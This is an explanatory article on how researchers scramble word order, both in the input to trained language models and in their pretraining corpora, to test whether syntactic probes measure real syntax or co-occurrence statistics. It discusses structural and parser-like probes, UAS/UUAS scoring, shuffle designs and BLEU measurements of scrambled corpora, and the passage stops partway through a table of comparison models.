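# Word-order shuffling as a test of syntactic probes

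## What syntactic probes measure and why word order is scrambled

A syntactic probe is a small supervised model that predicts a sentence's grammatical structure from the internal representations of another model, usually a language model whose weights stay frozen. Researchers build probes to find out what a language model has learned about grammar from raw text. They usually argue that if a probe predicts the structure well, the language model must encode that structure. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, note that a probe differs from a parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammar, mainly in its purpose. A parser has to be accurate on real text, whereas a probe has to reveal something about the underlying model. Most designers keep the probe small so that it cannot work out the grammar by itself.

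A syntactic probe can score fairly well on a language model pretrained on scrambled English, even though word order carries much of the language's grammar. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) permuted the words of every sentence in a corpus of books and Wikipedia articles, leaving no word in its original place, and pretrained a model on the result. A probe of this model identified the correct grammatical head for 79.4% of the words in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English sentences, compared with 87.0% for a model with the same architecture pretrained on ordinary text.

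Either much of grammar can be learned without word order, or the score depends partly on something other than grammar. Four years later, *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the same open question of whether probes find abstract syntax or rely on heuristic and statistical cues.

### How a masked language model represents a sentence

That experiment used RoBERTa, a variant of Google's BERT. Both learn by masked language modelling, in which some of the words in a passage are hidden, the model predicts them from the remaining words on either side, and its weights are adjusted to reduce its errors. The text has no grammatical labels. Sinha and colleagues stress how close this is to word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word by relating words to their neighbours within a small window. BERT widens the window to the whole sentence, replaces the simple product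 of two vectors with a deep network, and uses more data and computing power. Millière (2024) observes in *Language Models as Models of Language* that word2vec and its relatives treat text as a bag of words, ignoring order. The shuffling tests are largely meant to find out whether BERT's additions take it far beyond that.

BERT and RoBERTa produce contextual representations. Each layer outputs a vector for every word in the sentence, and that vector depends on the other words present. Word2vec, by contrast, assigns *bank* the same vector in every sentence. The base version of RoBERTa has 12 layers, and each vector has 768 numbers. These vectors are the probe's only input.

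The network's central operation, self-attention, passes information between words without regard to their positions. Designers therefore add a position embedding to each token, a vector that marks it as first, second, third and so on. Without position embeddings, *dog* would get exactly the same representation in "the dog chased a cat" and "a cat chased the dog". The shuffled model of Sinha and colleagues kept its position embeddings, which marked the positions of words in the scrambled sentences.

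Before a model of this kind processes text, subword segmentation splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. One method is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which keeps common words whole and cuts rare ones into fragments. *Unhappily* might become *un*, *happi* and *ly*. Treebank annotations apply to whole words, so researchers have to combine the fragments' vectors into one vector per word, usually by averaging them.

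### Scoring a dependency tree

A dependency tree represents a sentence's grammar as links from each word to the word it depends on, its head. One word, normally the main verb, has no head and forms the root. For "the dog chased a cat" the tree looks like this:

```
          chased
         /      \
       dog      cat
       /        /
     the       a
```

Suppose a probe makes two mistakes. It treats *dog* as the root and attaches *chased* to it, and it attaches *a* to *chased* instead of to *cat*.

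| Word | Correct head | Predicted head | Head right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | dog | dog | yes |
| dog | (root) chased | (none) | no |
| chased | (none) | dog | no |
| a | cat | chased | no |
| cat | chased | chased | yes |

The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words with the right head, here two out of five, or 40%. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of correct links that the prediction contains, regardless of which end is the head. The correct tree has four links: *the–dog*, *dog–chased*, *chased–cat* and *a–cat*. The prediction contains the first three, so its UUAS is 75%. It reverses the link between *dog* and *chased*, which gives both words the wrong head and lowers UAS but does not affect UUAS.

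For a whole test set, *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) pools the links of all sentences:

$$\mathrm{UUAS} = \frac{\sum_s |E_s \cap \hat{E}_s|}{\sum_s |E_s|}$$

Here $E_s$ is the set of links in the correct tree of sentence $s$, and $\hat{E}_s$ is the set in the predicted tree. Pooling gives every link equal weight, so a forty-word sentence counts almost ten times as much as a five-word one.

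Both measures leave out a lot of what a grammarian would call syntax. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell show how much by counting the possible trees for a five-word sentence. There are only 125 if the links have no direction or labels, but just over a billion if each link has a direction and one of the 36 relation labels in Universal Dependencies, a widely used annotation scheme. With only 125 trees to choose from, crude guesses do well. Joining each word of the example to its neighbour also gets three of the four links right.

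### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether a model's vectors contain entire trees in geometric form. They started from the distance between two words in a tree, which is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt's essay *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* illustrates this with "The chef who went to the store was out of food". *Store* and *was* are adjacent in the sentence but four links apart in the tree, while *chef* and *was* are one link apart. The undirected tree and the full set of distances each determine the other, which *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) states as a formal proposition.

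The probe consists of a single matrix $B$. It transforms the vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$ of two words and measures the squared distance between the results:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)$$

Training adjusts $B$ to minimise the absolute error between these squared distances and the tree distances in a parsed corpus, over all pairs of words. Dividing each sentence's error by the square of its length keeps long sentences from dominating. Because a model's vectors hold many kinds of information besides grammar, the matrix is used to pick out the part of the space, if there is one, where distance corresponds to distance in the tree.

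Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice, but there is also a geometric reason to expect squaring to work. If every link in a tree is a step of length one, at right angles to all the others, then *the* and *chased* are two perpendicular steps apart. The straight line between them has length √2, and its square is 2, the number of links. The same holds for any two words in any tree. Unsquared distance cannot match the number of links when three words attach to the same head, because three points cannot all be one unit from the head and two units from each other.

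To get a tree from the probe's distances, the researcher computes a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to build it is to add links from shortest to longest, skipping any that would close a loop. Suppose the probe's squared distances for the example are 0.9 for *the–dog*, 1.1 for *dog–chased*, 1.3 for *chased–cat*, 1.4 for *chased–a* and 1.6 for *a–cat*, with every other pair above 2. The first four links connect all five words, so the correct link *a–cat* would close a loop and is skipped. This produces the faulty tree from the table, with its UUAS of 75%.

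Distance is symmetric, so this probe can find which words belong together but not which of them is the head, and researchers therefore score it by UUAS. To recover direction, Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe in which the length of a word's transformed vector represents its depth in the tree. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) combines the two probes to obtain directed trees. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) applies the same protocol to much larger models, averaging subword vectors and fitting a separate $B$ with 64 rows at each layer.

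### The parser-like probe and Pareto probing

A structural probe tests one strict hypothesis about geometry, and Hewitt and Manning conceded that a deeper network would almost certainly parse better from the same vectors. Researchers have long disputed how powerful a probe should be. A very powerful probe may learn the task itself, so its success reflects its training more than the model's knowledge. But if a probe is very weak, it can use little beyond each word's identity, so it favours representations that encode only that identity.

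In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) proposed training many probes of varying complexity on the same representations, instead of looking for a single right probe size, and plotting accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes together form a frontier. Researchers can compare two models by their frontiers, or by the area each one encloses, which the paper calls the Pareto hypervolume.

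For simple linear probes, Pimentel and colleagues measure complexity from the probe's weight matrix. For other probes, they gauge capacity by randomly shuffling the correct answers in the training data and checking how many of the shuffled answers the probe can memorise. Shuffling these answers is different from scrambling the text on which a language model is pretrained.

They also argued for harder tasks than labelling parts of speech, which a dictionary lookup already does fairly well, and chose full dependency parsing. Their parsing probe is a cut-down version of an existing neural parser. Two small networks with the same architecture turn each word's vector into a "head" version and a "tail" version, the tail being the dependent word. A matrix $W$ then scores every possible pairing, and the scores become probabilities:

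$$\ell_{i,j} = h_{i,\text{head}} \cdot W \cdot h_{j,\text{tail}}, \qquad p(\text{head}=i \mid \text{tail}=j) = \frac{e^{\ell_{i,j}}}{\sum_{i'} e^{\ell_{i',j}}}$$

This probe predicts a head for each word, so UAS is the natural score for it. The original parser also contained a recurrent network that processed the sentence in order. Pimentel and colleagues removed that network, so their probe processes each word's vector separately until it pairs the words.

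Sinha and colleagues obtained their 79.4% and 87.0% with this parser-like probe. Neither it nor the structural probe receives word order as a separate input, so any information about order that either one uses has to come from the vectors. This makes removing word order a useful test.

### Two explanations of a high score

One explanation is that the language model has learned grammar. Older language software used a pipeline that tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, and then identified names, worked out who did what to whom, and decided which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained probes on BERT's layers and argued that the network represents these steps in roughly the traditional order, with syntax in earlier layers and meaning in later ones. In their introduction, they leave open whether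 such models learn real abstractions or only complex co-occurrence statistics. They also warn that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it.

The other explanation, which Sinha and colleagues favour, is that BERT and its relatives succeed mostly because they model co-occurrence statistics, meaning which words and groups of words appear in the same sentence, whatever their order. This idea goes back to the distributional hypothesis, usually traced to the linguist Zellig Harris in 1954. In *Distributional Semantics*, Lenci and Sahlgren state the hypothesis as the claim that the similarity in meaning of two words depends on the similarity of their linguistic contexts. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) recounts one of Harris's examples, in which *oculist* and *eye-doctor* occur in nearly the same surroundings, while the surroundings of *oculist*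 and *lawyer* overlap only in part. The overlap alone indicates how close the meanings are. Harris also hoped to use distribution to describe the structure of language, so the explanation based on co-occurrence uses a narrower notion of distribution than his.

Such statistics can help someone draw a tree even without word order. As an unordered set, the example sentence contains five words: *a*, *cat*, *chased*, *dog*, *the*. Someone who knows that articles go with nouns, and that chasing involves a chaser and something chased, will link both nouns to the verb. They can then guess which article goes with which noun, with an equal chance of getting both right or both wrong. The expected UUAS is therefore 75%. Who chased whom doesn't affect the score, since both nouns hang from the verb either way.

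The two explanations predict different results when word order is scrambled. An English parser depends on order, so if a high score reflects a learned parser, scrambling should lower the score to near that of a model that has no access to co-occurrence either. If the score reflects co-occurrence, it should stay high under scrambling, because a permuted sentence contains the same words, and should fall only when the words no longer belong together. Both effects may be present, in which case the score will fall between these two extremes, and the experiment should measure where.

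Sinha and colleagues argue that a model could recover only the most likely order from scrambled words, while syntax concerns the actual order. This is their answer to a possible defense of the pipeline, that a model might work out the original order and then learn grammar in the normal way. From the five words above, a model might well infer that the dog chased the cat, when the sentence may have said that the cat chased the dog. The prediction also depends on the language being English. In a language that marks subject and object by word endings, a parser could still recover much of the grammar without the word order.

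*The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (2025) removes word order and co-occurrence separately in its training texts. One version shuffles the words of an ordinary sentence, as in "Can when cooked eat it's your you supper." Another keeps the order and the verb but replaces the content words that would normally accompany *eat*, as in "You can eat your one when it's built."

Researchers can scramble word order at two points. In the first test, they feed scrambled sentences to a model pretrained on ordinary text and check whether a probe can still recover the trees of the original sentences. In the second, they scramble the pretraining text, train a model on it from scratch, and probe that model on sentences in their normal order.

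## Shuffling the sentences given to a trained model

Shuffling the input of a trained model is the easier of the two tests to run, because the language model stays unchanged and the researcher needs only a parsed corpus, a rule for reordering words and a probe. Interpreting the results is less simple, mainly because the model was not trained on scrambled sentences.

### Reordering the words and keeping the labels

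Each sentence in the corpus comes with a correct tree. The researcher permutes the words, runs the reordered sentence through the model and collects one vector per word. The tree still links the same words, so if *cat* depends on *chased* in the original sentence, it also does when the model reads "cat a the chased dog". If the permutation moves the word in position $i$ to position $\pi(i)$, a link between positions $i$ and $j$ becomes a link between $\pi(i)$ and $\pi(j)$. A program has to track each word by its original position rather than its spelling, because a sentence may contain *the* twice with two different heads.

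It is safer to shuffle whole words before splitting them into subwords. Shuffling afterwards scatters the pieces of a rare word through the sentence, so a lower score may reflect broken words as well as lost word order.

Permutations range from mild to severe. In *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021) cut each sentence into chunks of $n$ words, with any leftover words forming a shorter last chunk, and shuffled the chunks. With $n=1$, this shuffles individual words at random. With $n=3$, "the old dog chased a small cat" might become "chased a small cat the old dog", which keeps most words next to their original neighbours.

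### Four ways to train and test the probe

The researcher also has to decide which sentences the probe learns from. There are four combinations:

| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| natural | natural | The ordinary probe score, used for comparison |
| natural | shuffled | Whether structure survives in the form the probe has learned to read |
| shuffled | shuffled | How much structure a new probe can recover when the model reads scrambled words |
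| shuffled | natural | How far cues that do not depend on order go on ordinary sentences |

Testing a probe trained on natural sentences on shuffled ones is the most direct comparison, since only the input changes. But the result is easy to misread because structural probes tend to link words that stand close together. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* shows this with sentences that put adverbs between subject and verb, such as "The cat quickly and silently walks". A distance of three words lowered the probe's accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 percentage points.

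Relying on closeness mostly helps a probe on ordinary English, because many grammatical links join neighbouring words. After a full shuffle of an $n$-word sentence, two linked words are on average $(n+1)/3$ positions apart and have only a $2/n$ chance of being neighbours. In a twenty-word sentence, that is seven positions and a one-in-ten chance. A probe that relies on closeness will fail on these shuffled sentences even if the vectors still contain every grammatical link.

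Training a new probe on shuffled sentences removes this problem, because closeness between words no longer predicts anything. If the new probe succeeds where the old one failed, the information about structure may have survived in a different form, or the new probe may be relying on the words alone. If both probes fail, the structure is probably missing, at least in any form that a probe of that type can use.

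A probe trained on shuffled sentences and tested on natural ones cannot have learned from the original word order. Whatever it gets right must come from cues that shuffling leaves in place, so its score is a rough lower estimate of what those cues contribute. Sinha and colleagues applied a related method to whole models, shuffling the words in the examples used for fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task.

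### When a drop reflects unfamiliar input

The main objection to shuffling the input is that a drop in the score may have little to do with syntax. *Generalized Optimal Linear Orders* (2021) raises this objection when discussing how to feed reordered sentences to a pretrained encoder. Such sentences are effectively "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the encoder's training data. The paper considers it more reasonable to pretrain the encoder again on permuted text.

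Scrambling can disrupt a model very badly. Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, hid one content word in each sentence and tested whether two multilingual relatives of BERT, mBERT and XLM-R, could restore it. They used no trained probe, so their results concern the models' own predictions. In addition to shuffling all the words, they tried shuffling only the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and swapping heads with one of their dependents. Accuracy for XLM-R, on about 300 sentences per language, was as follows:

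| Language | Original order | All words shuffled | Content words shuffled | Heads and dependents swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.3% | 0.6% | 16.6% | 7.9% |
| German | 33.8% | 1.3% | 19.5% | 16.8% |
| Spanish | 33.8% | 1.3% | 17.5% | 10.0% |
| Russian | 29.3% | 1.3% | 14.7% | 7.8% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 11.0% |

Fully shuffling the sentences left the models almost unable to predict the right word, which was among their five guesses at most 6.7% of the time. A probe may still find some information in the vectors of a model that predicts this badly, but it would be odd to treat those vectors as representative of what the model knows.

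Shuffling reduced accuracy about as much in Russian as in English. XLM-R lost 96% of its accuracy in Russian and 98% in English, while mBERT lost 97% and 93%. The Russian results are the most surprising because Russian marks subjects and objects by word endings, so one might expect shuffling to do less damage. A plausible reason is that the shuffled sentences were unlike anything the models had seen, since Russian phrases can appear in many orders but Russian writers do not scatter prepositions and adjectives at random. Feldman and colleagues concede that their shuffles do not separate the effect of losing word order from the effect of losing well-formedness.

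Their milder shuffles also differ in how many words they move. In English, swapping heads and dependents moved 46% of the words, compared with 16% when only content words moved, so the larger loss from head swaps does not show that heads matter more. They suggest that German's endings and function words reduce the effect of head swaps. But these swaps moved only 34% of German words, which may explain part of the difference between the languages.

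An early use of permuted sentences provides a way to estimate the effect of unfamiliarity. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) studied encoders that compress a sentence into a single vector. They trained classifiers to predict from that vector the sentence's length, whether it contained a given word, and which of two words came first. They then repeated the experiments on randomly permuted sentences, without retraining the encoders.

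One of their encoders, skip-thought, learned from natural text by predicting the sentences before and after its input. On permuted sentences, its accuracy fell from 81.1% to 76.5% for word order and from 82.1% to 68.2% for length. Permuting a sentence does not change its length, so the 14-point drop cannot come from lost syntax. An encoder that had learned to reproduce its own input scored about the same on permuted sentences in all three tasks. The effect of shuffling therefore depends on the model and how it was trained. A study of syntactic probes could apply the same control by using a second probe to test the same shuffled sentences for a property that shuffling leaves intact.

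Adi and colleagues also tested a plain average of word vectors, which contains no information about word order. On natural sentences, a classifier using this average could still tell with 70% accuracy which of two words came first, because some words usually precede others in English. On permuted sentences, its accuracy fell to chance. The drop came entirely from the loss of the English regularities the classifier had relied on.

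### When a stable score proves little

A probe score that stays high after shuffling can also mislead. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B for units that are active mainly for one language. A unit could be a single neuron or a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into simpler components. They then shuffled the words within sentences and identified the units again. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese, the two sets of units overlapped heavily, often by more than 0.7 on a scale where 1 means identical. The overlap was lower for several languages written in the Latin alphabet, though mainly among the autoencoder features.

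They also trained linear probes to predict typological properties, general facts about a language such as its family, sounds and syntax. The probes did about equally well with units found only in normal text, only in shuffled text, or in both.

The labels describe whole languages, so a probe can predict that Japanese puts its verbs last as soon as it can tell from the characters that the text is Japanese. The results therefore don't show that these models represent syntax without using word order. Verma and colleagues themselves conclude that the units mostly encode surface form. When they switched off the units that had survived shuffling, Llama's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose to 2.79 times its normal level in Hindi and 1.12 times in English. Switching off the units found only in unshuffled text had much less effect, with ratios of 1.08 in Hindi and 0.96 in English.

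### Swapping the subject and the object

A better test would use sentences whose words suggest one answer and whose word order suggests another. Most English sentences are not like this. Given only *chef*, *onion* and *chopped*, nearly everyone can guess who did the chopping. Similarly, Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024) found in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* that in practical language tasks, scrambling changes a model's answers less when word order is redundant.

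Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, argue that this redundancy conceals how models use word order. Their probe predicts whether a noun is the subject or the object of a transitive verb. They chose English because its word order directly determines these roles. Each probe is a small network with 64 hidden units, trained on 864 subject nouns and 864 object nouns from ordinary parsed sentences. They trained one probe for each layer of BERT and of GPT-2, which reads from left to right, and another on the models' static word embeddings, which contain no information about context or position.

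This static probe also sorted the test nouns. A noun is prototypical if the static probe predicts its actual role, as it might for *chef* as a subject, and non-prototypical if it predicts the opposite role. For prototypical nouns, the probes were accurate at every layer. For non-prototypical nouns, probes on the early layers predicted the role the word itself suggests, and only probes past the middle of the network were accurate.

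Accuracy on these nouns starts low partly because they were chosen from the static probe's errors. The important result is the later improvement, which must come from context. Most nouns in any corpus are prototypical, so average accuracy is high at every layer and hides this pattern. A reader who saw only the average might conclude that BERT identifies subjects and objects from the start.

Context includes both the other words and their order. To separate the two, Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped the subject and object nouns of real sentences, producing pairs like "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef". They used only verbs whose subject and object were full nouns, either both singular or both plural. They excluded nouns that were part of compounds or names. Without retraining, the probes in the higher layers accurately classified the nouns as subjects or objects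 in both versions.

Swapping the subject and object is a sharper control than a random shuffle, because a probe that ignores word order cannot do well on it. The original and swapped sentences contain the same words, so such a probe has to give *onion* the same role in both, which fixes its accuracy at 50%. A random shuffle leaves the correct labels unchanged, so the same probe loses no accuracy. Unfamiliarity is also less of a problem with swapped sentences. They are odd but mostly grammatical, and their oddness could only make the probe's task harder, so it cannot explain a success.

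The automatic swaps garbled some sentences because they moved only the noun and left its modifiers behind. The sample that Papadimitriou and colleagues print includes the harmless "A hand raises her girl" but also "Professor interviewed Assistant Wikinews". Such errors presumably lower accuracy if they have any effect.

A more serious worry is that the probe might succeed by using a crude rule that the earlier noun is the subject. One experiment tested this by scrambling sentences so that no word moved more than two places, then training and testing new probes on them. Words that began early in a sentence mostly stayed early. Accuracy on prototypical nouns held steady across the layers, but accuracy on non-prototypical nouns was close to chance, so rough position was not enough to identify the subject. The test is less conclusive for short clauses, where moves of two places can reverse the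 nouns, as when "the onion chopped the chef" becomes "the the chef onion chopped".

Even with intact word order, a probe could rely on whether a noun comes before or after the verb, which is much less information than a parse. This cue is misleading in passives such as "the panther was punched by the tiger", where the tiger does the punching. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide whether two sentences assigned the same people to the roles of doer and receiver, and tested them on constructions absent from training. The study used 12 constructions, including passives and sentences like "It was the man who gave the woman the milk".

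Accuracy from the hidden units of BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for chance. The best of BERT's attention heads, the components that control how much each word draws on the others, reached 79%.

These results weaken the case for a general representation of roles, but they do not contradict the earlier finding. Denning and colleagues looked for the doer and receiver of an action, which differ from the grammatical subject and object in a passive sentence. They also used a single vector for the whole sentence, whereas Papadimitriou and colleagues used the noun's vector. Information about a noun's role may be present in the noun's vector but barely affect the sentence vector.

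### Phrase structure in the higher layers

Swaps can also test whether a model groups words into phrases. Alleman and colleagues did this mainly by measuring how far a model's vectors move when the input changes. They ran BERT on the original and the reordered sentence, put the second set of vectors back into the original order, and computed the distortion at layer $l$:

$$D_l = \frac{\lVert Z_l - P^{-1}\tilde{Z}_l \rVert}{\sqrt{Td}}$$

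$Z_l$ holds the standardised vectors of the original sentence, and $\tilde{Z}_l$ holds those of the reordered one. $P^{-1}$ undoes the permutation, $T$ is the number of words, and $d$ is the number of dimensions in each vector. A distortion of 0 means every word kept its vector. A value near $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, means the new vectors resemble the old ones no more than random vectors would.

Shuffling single words distorted BERT's representations from the early layers on, while shuffling longer chunks had little effect until the deeper layers. This suggests that deeper layers combine words over longer stretches of text.

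Long stretches of words need not be phrases, so the next experiment swapped two spans in each sentence. In one condition, both spans were complete phrases. In the control, the spans cut across phrase boundaries but had the same lengths, so both conditions moved the same number of words. Swapping complete phrases caused less distortion, even in the vectors of words that had not moved.

They then swapped pairs of adjacent words. The distortion was larger when the two words belonged to different phrases, and it grew with their distance in the syntax tree, especially in the model's higher layers. Untrained models did not show this pattern, so the pattern does not come from the architecture.

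Words in the same phrase also tend to occur together, so co-occurrence might explain the effect. To check, Alleman and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information of each pair of words, which is the logarithm of how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. Controlling for it reduced the link between distortion and phrase boundaries in BERT's top layer by about a quarter, from 0.042 to 0.031. In the first layer, there was no detectable link after the correction.

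This is some of the better evidence that a model trained on natural text responds to phrases themselves. But the correction covers only pairs of words. A model that had learned which three- or four-word sequences are common might also be affected more when a swap crosses a phrase boundary.

The study also tested three linear probes, trained on natural sentences, on sentences with two adjacent words swapped. Larger distortions had little effect on a probe for parts of speech but impaired a probe that reconstructs distances in the tree, and the effect was steeper when the swapped words were further apart in the tree. This was a constituency tree, which groups words into nested phrases, so the result does not carry over directly to UUAS.

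### Reordering that stays grammatical

In some languages, words can be reordered without making the sentence ungrammatical. Modern Greek marks subjects and objects by case, so "Anna saw the dog" can also begin with the verb. Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026), in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, built 128 sentences with a relative clause in either the usual subject-verb-object order or the less usual verb-subject-object one, and ran them through an 8-billion-parameter Greek version of Llama. Both orders are grammatical and have the same meaning, so the problem of unfamiliar input is much smaller.

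Their probe predicted the clause's word order from four summary statistics of the vectors that follow the start of the clause. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and fell towards chance in the last ones. They then trained a single probe on layers 20 to 31 and tested it on each earlier layer. In a group of early layers, it labelled 99.3% of the verb-first sentences and 98.0% of the subject-first sentences as subject-first. Around layer 22, the features that had predicted one order began to predict the other.

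The authors interpret this as late layers recoding sentences towards the usual order, but the evidence is thin. They trained the probe on layers where word order is hard to detect and gave it only four numbers per sentence. The usual order is also always subject-first in this design, so the results cannot distinguish a shift towards the usual order from a shift towards subject-first order.

The study shows that a failed transfer is weak evidence that information is missing. Probes trained on the early layers could decode the word order from those layers, but the probe trained on the late layers could not. Similarly, a probe trained on natural sentences may fail on shuffled ones even though the information is still present. Zacharopoulos and colleagues transferred their probe between layers, not between word orders. Training a dependency probe on one Greek word order and testing it on the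 other would be a cleaner version of the usual shuffling test.

### Choosing the shuffle

The right shuffle depends on the question. The table applies four of them to "the old dog chased a small cat".

| Shuffle | Result | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | small a chased cat old the dog | How much can a new probe recover from the words alone? |
| Local window of two places | old the chased dog small cat a | Is rough position enough? |
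| Phrase-respecting | a small cat chased the old dog | Does the model treat phrases as units? |
| Argument swap | the old cat chased a small dog | Do the vectors record roles that only word order reveals? |

Shuffling the whole sentence removes the most information and produces the least familiar input. It works best with a probe trained on shuffled sentences, because failure by a probe trained on normally ordered sentences shows very little. Local shuffles keep the input closer to ordinary text, but researchers should report how many words actually moved, since shuffles that move different numbers of words are hard to compare. Shuffles that keep phrases intact need a control that moves spans of the same length across phrase boundaries.

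Other permutations serve narrower purposes. *Sometimes We Want Translationese* (2021) lists several, including swapping only the nouns, swapping only the verbs, and reversing the whole sentence. Reversal keeps every pair of words the same distance apart, so it can show whether a structural probe failed on a random shuffle merely because related words had moved apart.

Argument swaps give the clearest answer about word order, but the labels have to stay with the positions instead of moving with the words. In the last row of the table, for example, *old* now describes the cat, and the cat is now the subject. The probe also has to predict roles, because UAS and UUAS do not depend on who chased whom.

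## Building a scrambled corpus and pretraining on it

In the second test, the language model trains only on scrambled text from the start, so nothing a probe finds in its vectors can have come from naturally ordered text.

Unfamiliar input is also less of a worry than in the first test. For a word-shuffled model, a natural sentence is just another possible word order. Sinha and colleagues measured how well each model predicted hidden words in text shuffled in different ways. The models pretrained on shuffled runs of two, three or four words did best on text shuffled the same way, so natural sentences are still slightly unusual input for them. The word-shuffled model had no such advantage on word-shuffled text.

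The difficulties now are choosing models for comparison and making sure of the corpus, which may retain more word order than it appears to.

### Scrambling one sentence

Sinha and colleagues wrote a program that takes a sentence (such as "the old dog chased a small black cat"), a random seed and a number *n*, the number of consecutive words to keep together in each run.

With *n* = 1, there are no runs to keep. The program puts the eight words in a random order and checks whether any word is still in its original place. It discards the order "a old cat the small dog chased black" because *old* is still second, then draws again until every word has moved, as in "small cat the a black chased old dog".

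Of the 40,320 possible orders of eight words, 14,833 pass this check. The paper's formula, (*N* − 1)!, undercounts them at 5,040. About 37% of orders pass for all but the shortest sentences, so the program needs fewer than three draws on average. A one-word sentence can never pass, so anyone rebuilding the program has to handle such sentences separately.

With *n* = 4, the program first joins words together:

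1. It picks a random starting point that leaves room for four words. Suppose it picks the second word. It then fuses *old dog chased a* into one item, which leaves five items: *the*, *old dog chased a*, *small*, *black* and *cat*.
2. It looks for another run of four unfused words. There is only one word to the left of the fused item and three to the right, so it stops.
3. It permutes the five items and applies the same check to them, rejecting any order that leaves an item in place.

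| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | the old dog chased a small black cat |
| *n* = 1 | small cat the a black chased old dog |
| *n* = 4 | black the cat small old dog chased a |

Each fusion reduces the number of items by *n* − 1. The paper gives *n* + 1, but its example of a six-word sentence becoming three items fits *n* − 1.

The paper's description and pseudocode also differ on some short sentences. If the program had fused the first four words of the example, the last four could have formed a second run. In the description, fusing continues until no starting point is left, so the two halves of the sentence would change places. The pseudocode requires more than one available starting point, so it would leave the last four words loose. This stricter rule has the advantage of never fusing a four-word sentence into a single item that cannot move.

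Sinha and colleagues drew one permutation per sentence, which kept the corpus at its original size. However, pretraining makes dozens of passes over the corpus, and each sentence appears in the same scrambled order every time. Drawing a new permutation on each pass would make it harder for the model to memorise particular orders.

The published samples show another weakness. "All species of 'Datura' are poisonous, especially their seeds and flowers." becomes "seeds and species of poisonous, 'Datura' their are All flowers. especially". The capital letter still marks the original first word, and the full stop, which moved with *flowers*, marks the last. Lowercasing the text and separating punctuation from words before shuffling would remove both clues. Reusing random seeds can also leak information about word order, as can shuffling before subword segmentation.

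### How many word sequences survive

The program checks each word's position but not whether neighbouring words stay together. In the *n* = 1 example, *old dog* moves from the second and third places to the last two but stays intact. The Datura sentence also keeps *seeds and* and *species of*.

When a sentence of *N* words is shuffled at random, each of its *N* − 1 neighbouring pairs has a 1/*N* chance of staying together in the original order. On average, just under one pair survives per sentence, whatever the sentence's length. That is about a fifth of the pairs in a five-word sentence but only a twenty-fifth in a 25-word sentence, so short sentences keep a larger share of their word order.

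Sinha and colleagues measured how much word order survived in the real corpus by comparing a million scrambled sentences with the originals. They used BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the word sequences two texts share. BLEU-2 covers single words and pairs, BLEU-3 adds sequences of three, and BLEU-4 adds sequences of four. A score of 1 means all these sequences match.

| Corpus | BLEU-2 | BLEU-3 | BLEU-4 |
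|---|---|---|---|
| Single words shuffled | 0.493 | 0.177 | 0.040 |
| Runs of two shuffled | 0.754 | 0.432 | 0.226 |
| Runs of three shuffled | 0.824 | 0.650 | 0.405 |
| Runs of four shuffled | 0.811 | 0.671 | 0.553 |

BLEU is normally a geometric mean, here of the match rates for single words and for pairs. Scrambling keeps every word, so the single words always match and raise the score. The 0.493 in the first row therefore corresponds to about a quarter of the pairs surviving, not half. This is still more than chance would leave in sentences of ordinary length. The result depends partly on how the scoring program handles sentences with no matching pair, so differences between the rows are more reliable than the individual values.

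Runs of four score slightly below runs of three on BLEU-2, probably because longer runs leave more words outside any run. In an eight-word sentence, one run of four preserves three of the seven adjacent word pairs, while two runs of three preserve four.

The word-shuffled model is the proper test of whether syntax can be learned without word order. The corpora with longer runs keep much of the local order of English, and many grammatical links join neighbouring words, so a high probe score for the model trained on runs of four is weak evidence that it can.

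### What each comparison model isolates

A shuffled model's probe score is hard to interpret without scores from other models, so Sinha and colleagues assembled a set of models whose training text or architecture allows them to learn different things.

| Model | Pretraining text | What it can learn from the text | What a comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-order | Ordinary text | Word order, co-occurrence, frequency | (upper reference point) |
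| 2-, 3- and 4-gram-shuffled | Sentences with runs of *n* words permuted | Order within runs, co-occurrence, frequency | With word-shuffled: short-range order |
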